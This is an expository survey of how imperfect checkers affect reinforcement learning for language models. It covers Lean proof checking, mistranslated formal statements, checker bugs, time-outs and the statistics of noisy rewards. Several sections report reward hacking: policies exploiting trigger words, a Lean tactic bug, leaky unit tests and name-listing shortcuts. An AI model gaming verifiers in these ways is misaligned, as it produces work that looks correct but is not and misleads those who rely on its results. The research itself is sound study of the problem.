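The reward in theorem proving is usually 1 for a complete proof that passes the checker and 0 for anything else, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) follows this pattern and adds a format reward. Under a pass/fail reward, a long proof with one wrong line gets the same score as nonsense, so *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean to reward individual steps.

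Lean's error messages can be as helpful as its pass-or-fail verdicts. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes models that use these messages to revise their proofs. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter version proved 84.6% of the problems within 32 attempts each. That beat a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 about 80 times its size, as *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) notes. A 32-billion-parameter version proved 88.1%, and 90.4% when it could correct its own proofs.

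Newer systems work on research mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals. By 2 October 2026, the system Axiom Prover had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of them. The journal had already published proofs of these theorems, so the result does not show that the system could have discovered them.

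Lean can reject correct mathematics that a policy has formalized badly. For *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of advanced algebra, experts examined failed formal proofs by two DeepSeek models in cases where the informal reasoning was correct. One model made errors in using Lean itself in 36 of 39 attempts, and the other did so in 70 of 71. Rejecting these attempts is correct if the goal is a formal proof, but not if the goal is sound reasoning.

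The difference matters when developers use Lean to label ordinary written proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses this method to build a dataset of more than 150,000 labelled steps without human annotation. In an audit of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors, a language model classified 13 as sound. Most of those 13 had been labelled as errors because their Lean versions failed for formal reasons.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

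Even a flawless kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several ways the translation can go wrong. It may omit a condition or half of the question. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n is false for n = 0.

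Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 warnings. The software could certify a fault, such as a counterexample or a contradictory assumption, for 398 of these warnings. More than half of the 398 came from one benchmark. The counts are not an error rate, because many versions overlap and a warning may be a false alarm.

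Careful human work reduces such faults but does not eliminate them. The 50 statements from the *Annals* had passed manual review, but language models then found real mistakes in 11 of them. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of 227 textbook statements, a majority of human reviewers approved at least three translations that Lean later showed to be unfaithful.

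Automated judges can be far more lenient than human experts. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) compares an automated judge with experts on statements from two translation models. The judge approved 97.5% of the first model's statements, while the experts approved 62.7%. For the second model, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. A developer who relied on the judge would have thought the two models almost equally good.

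If a faulty statement is unprovable, every attempt scores 0, and under GRPO the policy learns nothing from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, a policy can prove any conclusion by deriving the contradiction, and it earns full reward without solving the intended problem. If the statement is too weak, the policy can earn full reward with less work. Aristotle, an AI prover, resolved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a formal version weaker than the one Erdős intended, and the mistranslation was noticed only because the proof was trivial.

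The risk is greater when the policy writes the formal statement as well as the proof. In the method of Ali and colleagues, the solver checks each step against the policy's translation of the clues. If the policy misreads a clue but reasons correctly from the misreading, it can receive a reward of up to 0.60 for a wrong answer. A right answer with no creditable steps receives more, 0.85, but the process reward still reinforces the misreading.

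### Valid arguments and right answers

A valid argument can start from false premises. Given "all birds can fly" and "penguins are birds", a solver correctly confirms that "penguins can fly" follows. A reward for validity alone would give this argument full marks, and a policy that can choose its premises could pick whichever ones make the conclusion easy to derive. Puzzles avoid the problem because their clues are stipulated to be true. For a question about medicine or history, something other than the solver has to check the premises.

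A policy can also reach a right answer by bad reasoning. When Sun and Meel left out the equivalence reward, 91.2% of answers were right but only 80.6% of formulas were. If both figures cover the same outputs, at least a tenth of the outputs combined a right answer with a wrong formula. This is unsurprising for yes-or-no questions, where a wrong formula often gives the same answer as the right one. When Ali and colleagues removed the novelty and contradiction terms from their reward, the model's reasoning passed Z3's consistency check in only 81% of solved puzzles, compared with 96% under the full reward.

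### Faults in the checkers

The checking software can be unsound. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a tactic could report success although no finished proof had passed the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this fault. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they show that a trained model can run into a fault its developers had missed. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites the same case to argue for kernel-level audits.

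Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a fault in a Lean function for cutting strings let Lean mark a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. This fault also lay outside the kernel, but the kernel had two soundness faults in July 2026. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one that a person found with the help of an AI model. Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

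The other, more serious fault came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which its publisher had produced with AI assistance. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced example, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A false proof could also get past Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. A separately written checker did not share this fault but had another, and a single false proof could exploit both.

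SMT solvers have similar problems, and TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports one in a solver that engineers use to verify cryptographic programs. But kernel faults seem rare compared with faulty statements. For a developer who trains a prover on thousands of machine-translated problems, translation errors are probably the greater risk.

### Time-outs

Checking a proposed solution to a puzzle is quick, but the time needed to decide whether one exists can grow exponentially with the number of variables. SMT solvers also accept some kinds of formula for which no algorithm always finds an answer. Software therefore sets a time limit for the solver, which may also return "unknown".

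Like the crashes described earlier, a time-out that scores 0 can penalise a correct output, such as a valid proof that needs 70 seconds when the limit is 60. The time-out leaves the checker sound but no longer complete. False rejections fall mostly on long or difficult proofs, so training favours proofs that are quick to check. They may also vary from run to run, since a proof that finishes in 55 seconds on an idle machine may time out on a busy one.

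While preparing their example solutions, Sun and Meel dropped puzzles on which the solver timed out, which removes the errors along with some of the hardest cases. Ganguly and colleagues give time-outs and "unknown" results a separate status from entailment and contradiction. A developer could do the same in a reward by leaving unresolved outputs out of the group average. The policy would then learn nothing from them, which does less harm than teaching it that they were wrong.

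### Whether harm can be specified formally

The case for specifying safety properties formally is strongest for actions. For example, a program can check a log to see whether an agent deleted a file outside its working folder or sent a payment above a limit without approval. A checker for such a rule can be sound and complete. A solver can also find conflicts between formal rules by searching for a situation in which no response would satisfy all of them.

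*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies this idea to policies written as program code, which check each output exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on deliberately weakened versions of the check while the exact version scored every output in parallel. In every replication, training on one of the weakened checks led to lower true reward than training on the exact check. According to the paper, nearly every verifier outside mathematics and code is only a proxy for what its designers want.

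A formal rule for toxicity might be that a text is unacceptable if it demeans a person or group and does not quote the demeaning words in order to object to them. A solver can apply the "if", "and" and "not" without error, but it cannot determine whether a sentence demeans anyone. A human reader or a classifier has to make that judgement, for example about the earlier comment that the new colleague should be kept away from the accounts. If the rule uses three such judgements, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others, all three are right only 86% of the time. Training can also still exploit the classifier's errors.

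One could define the predicate formally, for instance as "contains a word from a fixed list". The check would then be exact, but it would pass the comment about the colleague and reject one that quotes a slur to condemn it.

Splitting the rule into predicates still has some value. If a filter rejects a reply to abuse, its developers can see whether the classifier misread the reply or the rule had no exception for it. If the rule had no exception, they can add one without retraining anything. They can also test each predicate separately. But someone has to label examples of demeaning text, and annotators would disagree about those labels in the ways described earlier.

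## Random errors in a reward check

All the checks described so far make mistakes, but developers still train on their results. Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse. They mostly just slow learning, because they average out over a long run. A common defence of imperfect checks is that all their mistakes average out this way.

A checker's errors are random if it gives the wrong verdict with a fixed probability that depends only on whether the output is good. For example, a checker makes random errors if it rejects 20% of right answers regardless of their wording or notation. The verifier that accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000 makes a systematic error, because that wrong answer passes every time. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors, but it can't make random errors more or less likely by changing how it writes.

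### Youden's index

Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of good outputs that a check accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, a good output earns TPR on average and a bad one earns FPR. The difference is

J = TPR − FPR

In statistics, J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a coin toss, and −1 for a check that is always wrong.

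Unlike precision, J does not depend on how common good outputs are. For the toxicity filter in the earlier example, which accepts 98% of harmless outputs and 10% of toxic ones, J is 0.88 no matter how rare toxic text is.

Suppose a policy answers one question 1,000 times and is right 400 times. The table compares two checks on these answers, taken as one large group.

| | Helpful check | Misleading check |
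|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 320 of 400 (80%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 180 of 600 (30%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| J | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.40 | +0.08 |

Training with the helpful check makes right answers more probable, though a perfect check would do so about twice as strongly, with advantages of +1.22 for right answers and −0.82 for wrong ones. Training with the misleading check makes wrong answers more probable. Right answers make up 40% of all answers, 64% of those the helpful check accepts, and 36% of those the misleading check accepts. In general, J is positive exactly when accepted answers are more likely to be right than answers overall.

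### The direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this reasoning from one step to a whole training run. They assume that a policy's outputs for a prompt fall into a few recurring approaches, each good or bad. Let p be the probability of a bad output. Under GRPO, the average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With one good approach and one bad one, p changes at the rate

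dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1. At J = 0 there is no systematic movement. The last factor is zero when p is 1, so the policy learns nothing from a question that it never answers correctly.

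On this account, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, provided J is positive. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J = 0.5 check takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. That estimate holds only early in training. If 60% of answers are wrong at the start, the equation implies that the helpful check in the table needs 2.3 times as many steps as a perfect check to reach 10% wrong, 4.5 times as many to reach 1%, and 13 times as many to reach 0.1%. Late in training, a perfect check rejects almost nothing, so σ is small and each rejection has a large effect. The helpful check still rejects a fifth of right answers at that stage, so the few wrong answers are hard to distinguish from the right ones it rejects.

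The derivation also assumes that each update is small, that the outputs come from the current policy, that errors are independent, and that enough samples are drawn for chance differences between groups to cancel. It leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. When Rad and colleagues add that penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors lower J, which weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles closer to the reference model and its final accuracy is lower, however long the run.

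To test the theory, they trained a model with 3 billion weights on 10,239 Python problems, without the penalty, and flipped the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
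| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, so it is less clear that they would eventually catch up. A developer with a fixed budget would get a worse model from a noisy check.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their formulas for the last stage of training, but under those formulas, the check that never rejects a good program does better. The value of σ early in training explains the result better. When only 13% of programs are good, σ is about 0.19 for the check that makes only false rejections and 0.44 for the one that makes only false acceptances, so the equation predicts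 learning more than twice as fast with the false rejections. The advantage reverses once more than half of the programs are good. The experiment therefore supports preferring strict checks on hard problems, but not on easy ones.

### Correcting the reward

If the two error rates are known, a developer can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the reward r with

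corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A good output has an average r of TPR, so its average corrected reward is (TPR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR) = 1. A bad output has an average r of FPR, so its average corrected reward is 0. These are the rewards a perfect check would give.

For the helpful check in the example, an accepted answer gets (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.

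The correction works only on average, and a single wrong answer that passes still gets a reward of 1.4. The gap between the two corrected rewards is 1/J, so at J = 0.1 it is 10 and training becomes unstable. The developer also needs to know both error rates, which usually requires someone to judge samples of accepted and rejected outputs. Gupta and Joshi point out that in GRPO the correction has no effect unless it is applied after the rewards are normalized, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns rewards of 1.4 and −0.6 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

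Cai and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that needs only the false-rejection rate, m. It multiplies the update for an accepted output by m and the update for a rejected output by m − 1. If m = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8. The checker accepts 80% of good outputs and rejects 20%, so their average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The average for bad outputs is −J. Training therefore makes bad outputs less likely, and good ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The method estimates m during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. This estimate assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer.

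When Cai and colleagues added random errors to the reward, accepting 10% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones, both corrections brought accuracy almost back to the level of clean training. Gupta and Joshi report that with real checkers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule. Both corrections assume that errors don't depend on an output's content, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can.

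### Errors redrawn at each step

In the most encouraging experiment, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and reversed the test results at random. The score was the average share of tests passed, with a deduction for badly formatted answers. It rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 after training with no results reversed. With up to 20% of results reversed, the score stayed within 0.01 of 0.890, and at 30% it was about 0.02 lower. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially.

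The validation set had only 90 problems, so these figures are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. The formatting penalty was also never reversed, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format.

Reversing 20% of results gives J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, training with a check at J = 0.7 lost more than a quarter of the gain from clean training. The difference is most likely due to the length of training. Plesner and colleagues trained on only 374 problems, and scores had levelled off by the evaluations they compared, so the noisy runs had time to catch up.

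The noise also took an unusually mild form. A single random draw decided whether to reverse the results for the whole group of outputs, with a new draw each time the problem came up again. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage, so if q is the probability of a reversal, the advantages are on average (1 − 2q) times their clean values. At q = 0.2, the average signal is 60% as strong as the clean one and still in the right direction.

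Reversing results for individual outputs distorts the comparison between them. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when results were reversed for whole groups and 0.863 when they were reversed for individual outputs. Clean training reached 0.884. The 0.863 figure comes from only two runs.

This study can't show whether precision or recall matters more. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates. For each group of outputs, they used one random draw to determine whether to fail everything that should pass, and another to determine whether to pass everything that should fail. If only one of these happens, every output gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that group. If both happen, the advantages are reversed. Swapping the two error rates therefore has no effect on training, apart from the formatting penalty.

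Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion weights and at 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Both judges recognised over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. Its lower precision may be a result of the worse policy rather than the cause, because each judge was scored on its own policy's outputs, and precision falls when fewer outputs are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to put precision first, but the study's current version does not support that advice.

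### Errors tied to the question

Real checkers often repeat the same mistake on the same question. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that a widely used mathematics checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those confirmed 199.

The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. Other papers sometimes quote it as the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a checker accepts 792 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and rejects 208, of which 80 are correct. Then 38.5% of its rejections are wrong, but it rejects only 9% of the correct answers (80 of 872).

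The most common causes were words in an answer where the checker accepted only mathematics, differences in format, and differences in notation. These errors are not random, because if the answer key contains a phrase that the checker cannot parse, the checker may reject every right answer to that question. J is then 0 for that question, even if it is close to 1 for the others.

In a training run on 5,000 hard problems, the checker rejected every answer in the group for about 50% of prompts early on, while the language models did so for only 35%. In the 15% of prompts where only the checker rejected everything, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but it received zero reward for every answer and so learned nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false rejections raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. The uncorrected run also improved more slowly at first.

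A wrong answer key does more harm than an unreadable one. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on a dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong scored within 5 points of models trained on correct labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the dataset and found that at least 16.4% of the labels were right. Removing these left 12,769 problems, each labelled with a wrong answer that the model itself had given.

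Training on these labels gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than training with a reward for putting any answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong labels with right ones, accuracy fell by 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. The word "destructive" in the paper's title seems too strong for the lower end of that range. Even the model trained only on wrong labels solved more problems than the untrained model on the first attempt, but it solved fewer when both had several attempts.

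On a mislabelled question, the check rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong one. If half of the policy's wrong answers match the label, J is −0.5 for that question. If a fifth of the questions are like this and the check is perfect on the rest, the average J is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The harm is greater than the slower learning this average suggests, because the check rewards the same wrong answer to a mislabelled question every time, and more training makes the policy more likely to give it.

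Repetition largely explains the contrast with the MBPP experiment. If a policy attempts a problem ten times and each result has a 20% chance of being reversed, the chance that most of the results are reversed is below 1%. If instead 20% of the labels are wrong, every attempt at a mislabeled problem gets the wrong signal. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies similarly, by distinguishing random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes.

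The correction that uses only the false-rejection rate did not help with wrong labels, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true rates. It applies one average rate to every question, but the actual rate was 0 on some questions and 100% on others. Four other modifications of GRPO did no better. With half of the labels wrong, all five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels.

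Human labelling errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. The five models they tested were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate random flips. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a model will improve.

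### Independence within a group

GRPO compares outputs within a group, so it matters whether a check's errors in that group are independent. Evidence suggests they are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors on the same prompt are no more alike than errors on different prompts, and 1 would mean that the checker errs on all eight answers or none. By the standard formula for clustered samples, eight verdicts with a correlation of 0.53 give about as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent verdicts. A developer who estimates that rate from many answers to a few prompts will therefore be overconfident.

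If every output has the same error rates, the corrected reward is right on average even when errors within a group are correlated. But errors can also be correlated because some prompts have higher error rates than others, and then a correction based on the average rates is wrong for most prompts. Gupta and Joshi note that differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the 0.53 correlation.

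This second explanation is more plausible for a rule-based checker, because the program makes no random choices. It always gives the same verdict on the same answer to the same question, so errors that occur together in a group will tend to recur whenever the prompt does. Time-outs on a busy machine and the verdicts of a language model that samples its output are more like the redrawn errors in the MBPP experiment.

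## Systematic errors and their exploitation

Three conditions must hold before a developer can conclude from 99% accuracy on a test set that a check is safe to train against. The test outputs must resemble those the policy will write in training, the error rate must stay the same as the policy changes, and the errors must be unrelated to any behaviour the policy can learn. Random errors meet the last two conditions by definition, but systematic errors may meet none of the three.

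Suppose a check judges answers correctly, except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. A test set has 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and 10 of the wrong ones contain the phrase. The check is 99% accurate and accepts only 2% of the wrong answers. In training, every wrong answer with the phrase earns full reward, so the phrase becomes more common. Once every answer contains it, the same check accepts all the wrong answers, and its accuracy falls to 50% if half of the answers are still wrong.

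The premise about test outputs can fail even without training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

Ray notes that Amodei and colleagues identified reward hacking as a concrete problem for AI safety. Some policies hack the reward by tampering with the scoring itself, for example by rewriting the tests, while others write outputs that the scoring wrongly accepts. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the typical sign of hacking is that verifier reward rises while performance on the intended task declines.

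### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues added known faults to a perfect verifier and trained models on the rewards it gave. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true answer, so they could track the true reward alongside the faulty one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each of 64 new problems per step.

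The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved in a single attempt after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
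| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues use "delay" to describe cases where the true reward lags behind clean training but ends up close to it. Random errors and systematic false rejections both caused delays, though the term fits only loosely for OLMo3-7B with random false rejections, which finished 13.5 points below clean training.

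In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls well below the clean level. With the 10% tolerance, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all outputs then received a reward of 1, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. Qwen3 lost 16 points and OLMo3 lost 39 with this fault, compared with 3 and 6 when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

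Collapse means the true reward eventually falls. The "python" models ended up far worse at arithmetic than before training, even though the faulty verifier was accepting nearly everything they wrote. The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model.

Systematic false rejections did less harm because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to fool the language detector. Accuracy improved, but after a longer delay. However, a policy can avoid a false rejection only if the verifier accepts another form of the correct answer, so it learns nothing in a subject area where the verifier rejects everything.

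### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

The models changed their answers to suit the rewarded word rather than just inserting it. When the word was "Certainly", they started with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When it was "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output, since no software ran it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t, where a trigger is any feature that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer:

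C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

A* is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so right answers have an A* of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in four answers and three of those are right, C is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If only one is right, C is −0.5. The faulty verifier accepts all four answers in both cases, so training makes the trigger and whatever way of answering accompanies it more common.

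To test this explanation, they did about 60 shorter training runs, each with a different three-token trigger phrase. Four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

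Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. The policy that earned reward for "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy stopped using it, probably because correct answers without the phrase also earned full reward and became common before the policy had written the phrase often enough to reinforce it.

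A policy can't exploit a fault it never triggers. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so a fault that gave undeserved reward for the word had no effect on it. An unreliable fault is also harder to exploit. When "python" earned that reward only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

Earlier training can teach a model a behavior that a flawed reward later reinforces. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were first trained to imitate examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

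### One-sided tolerance and occasional true checks

A check that makes fewer errors can still lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues made the verifier's tolerance one-sided, so that it accepted only errors above the true answer or only errors below it. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, yet both gave worse results, especially for OLMo3.

A one-sided tolerance in a verifier may push the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the true answer is 100. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy that makes small mistakes is safest aiming for 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, because an attempt at 100 that comes out slightly low earns no reward.

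For the instruction-tuned model, which could already get close to the right answer, even the symmetric tolerance led to collapse at every width tested except one part in ten thousand, which still caused a plateau. The verifier in Xin's audit that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 has the same tolerance.

The researchers then used the true verifier for some of the steps. One step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. With "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the true verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes correcting the update with correctness labels for a sample of outputs, and reports that this reduced hacking and raised correctness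 in contextual bandits, which are much simpler decision problems than writing text.

### Faults in real test suites

Egashira and colleagues deliberately chose simple faults, but the test suites that developers use as rewards for code also have unintended ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, a model must fix a reported bug in a real project, and its patch is checked by running tests. Rajan had a language model write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared their behaviour with that of the developers' own fix.

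With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong. The rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when counting only tasks where the difference showed up on an input mentioned in the bug report.

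An attacker's success rate shows how many weaknesses exist but not how often an ordinary model exploits them, so Rajan also checked 873 patches from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Each patch had been included because it passed its tests. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fix. A language model judged about a third of these, or 6.9% of all the patches, to be wrong fixes. A second model was stricter, and the figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the two reviews are combined. No person labelled any of the cases.

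Other suites often make the opposite error and reject correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training set, 1,091 of which had tests that rejected correct patches. Revising a suite can leave some faults in place. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 387 of a benchmark's 731 tasks for engineers to revise, and Rajan's attacker still got past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised version.

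### Training on a leaky suite

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what such faults do to a policy, which an audit can't show. The main analyses were fixed before the data existed. Zhang trained copies of one coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Only the reward differed. One group had to pass MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other had to pass a separate set of about 105 per problem.

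Training against the original tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher than training against the larger set of tests. Zhang scored both groups of models on held-out problems using the larger set, and the models trained on that set were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the limit of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance. But training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the two sets of held-out problems, so a loss of 0.75 would be at least a quarter of the gain.

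Zhang located the faults in the original tests with a small audit before training, sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. On the 77 problems flagged by the audit, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training also failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Some of these programs were correct, because the larger set also has faults. After reviewing all 2,821 cases, Zhang classified 47.6% as real bugs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%.

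The policy did not seem to learn to exploit the leak. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed near 15% throughout training, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. The share did not grow in an 800-step repetition with two other small models either, although one of them had too few runs to rule out a modest rise.

### When a policy learns the fault

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a verifier fault that policies learn to exploit. In their task, a model sees descriptions of trains, labelled by whether each goes east, and must give a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the rule labels each train in the problem correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

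To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues test each answer on a copy of the problem in which the trains and cars have new names. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with verifiable rewards, gave some answers that passed only the original problem. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which according to the paper had no such training, gave none.

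These shortcuts became more common on harder problems, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. They also increased with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. The model families differ in many ways besides their rewards, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues provided stronger evidence with a controlled experiment, training one copy of a model with the usual verifier and another with the renaming verifier. Partway through training with the usual verifier, a gap opened between the model's reward and its reward on renamed problems, and kept widening. The gap stayed near zero with the renaming verifier.

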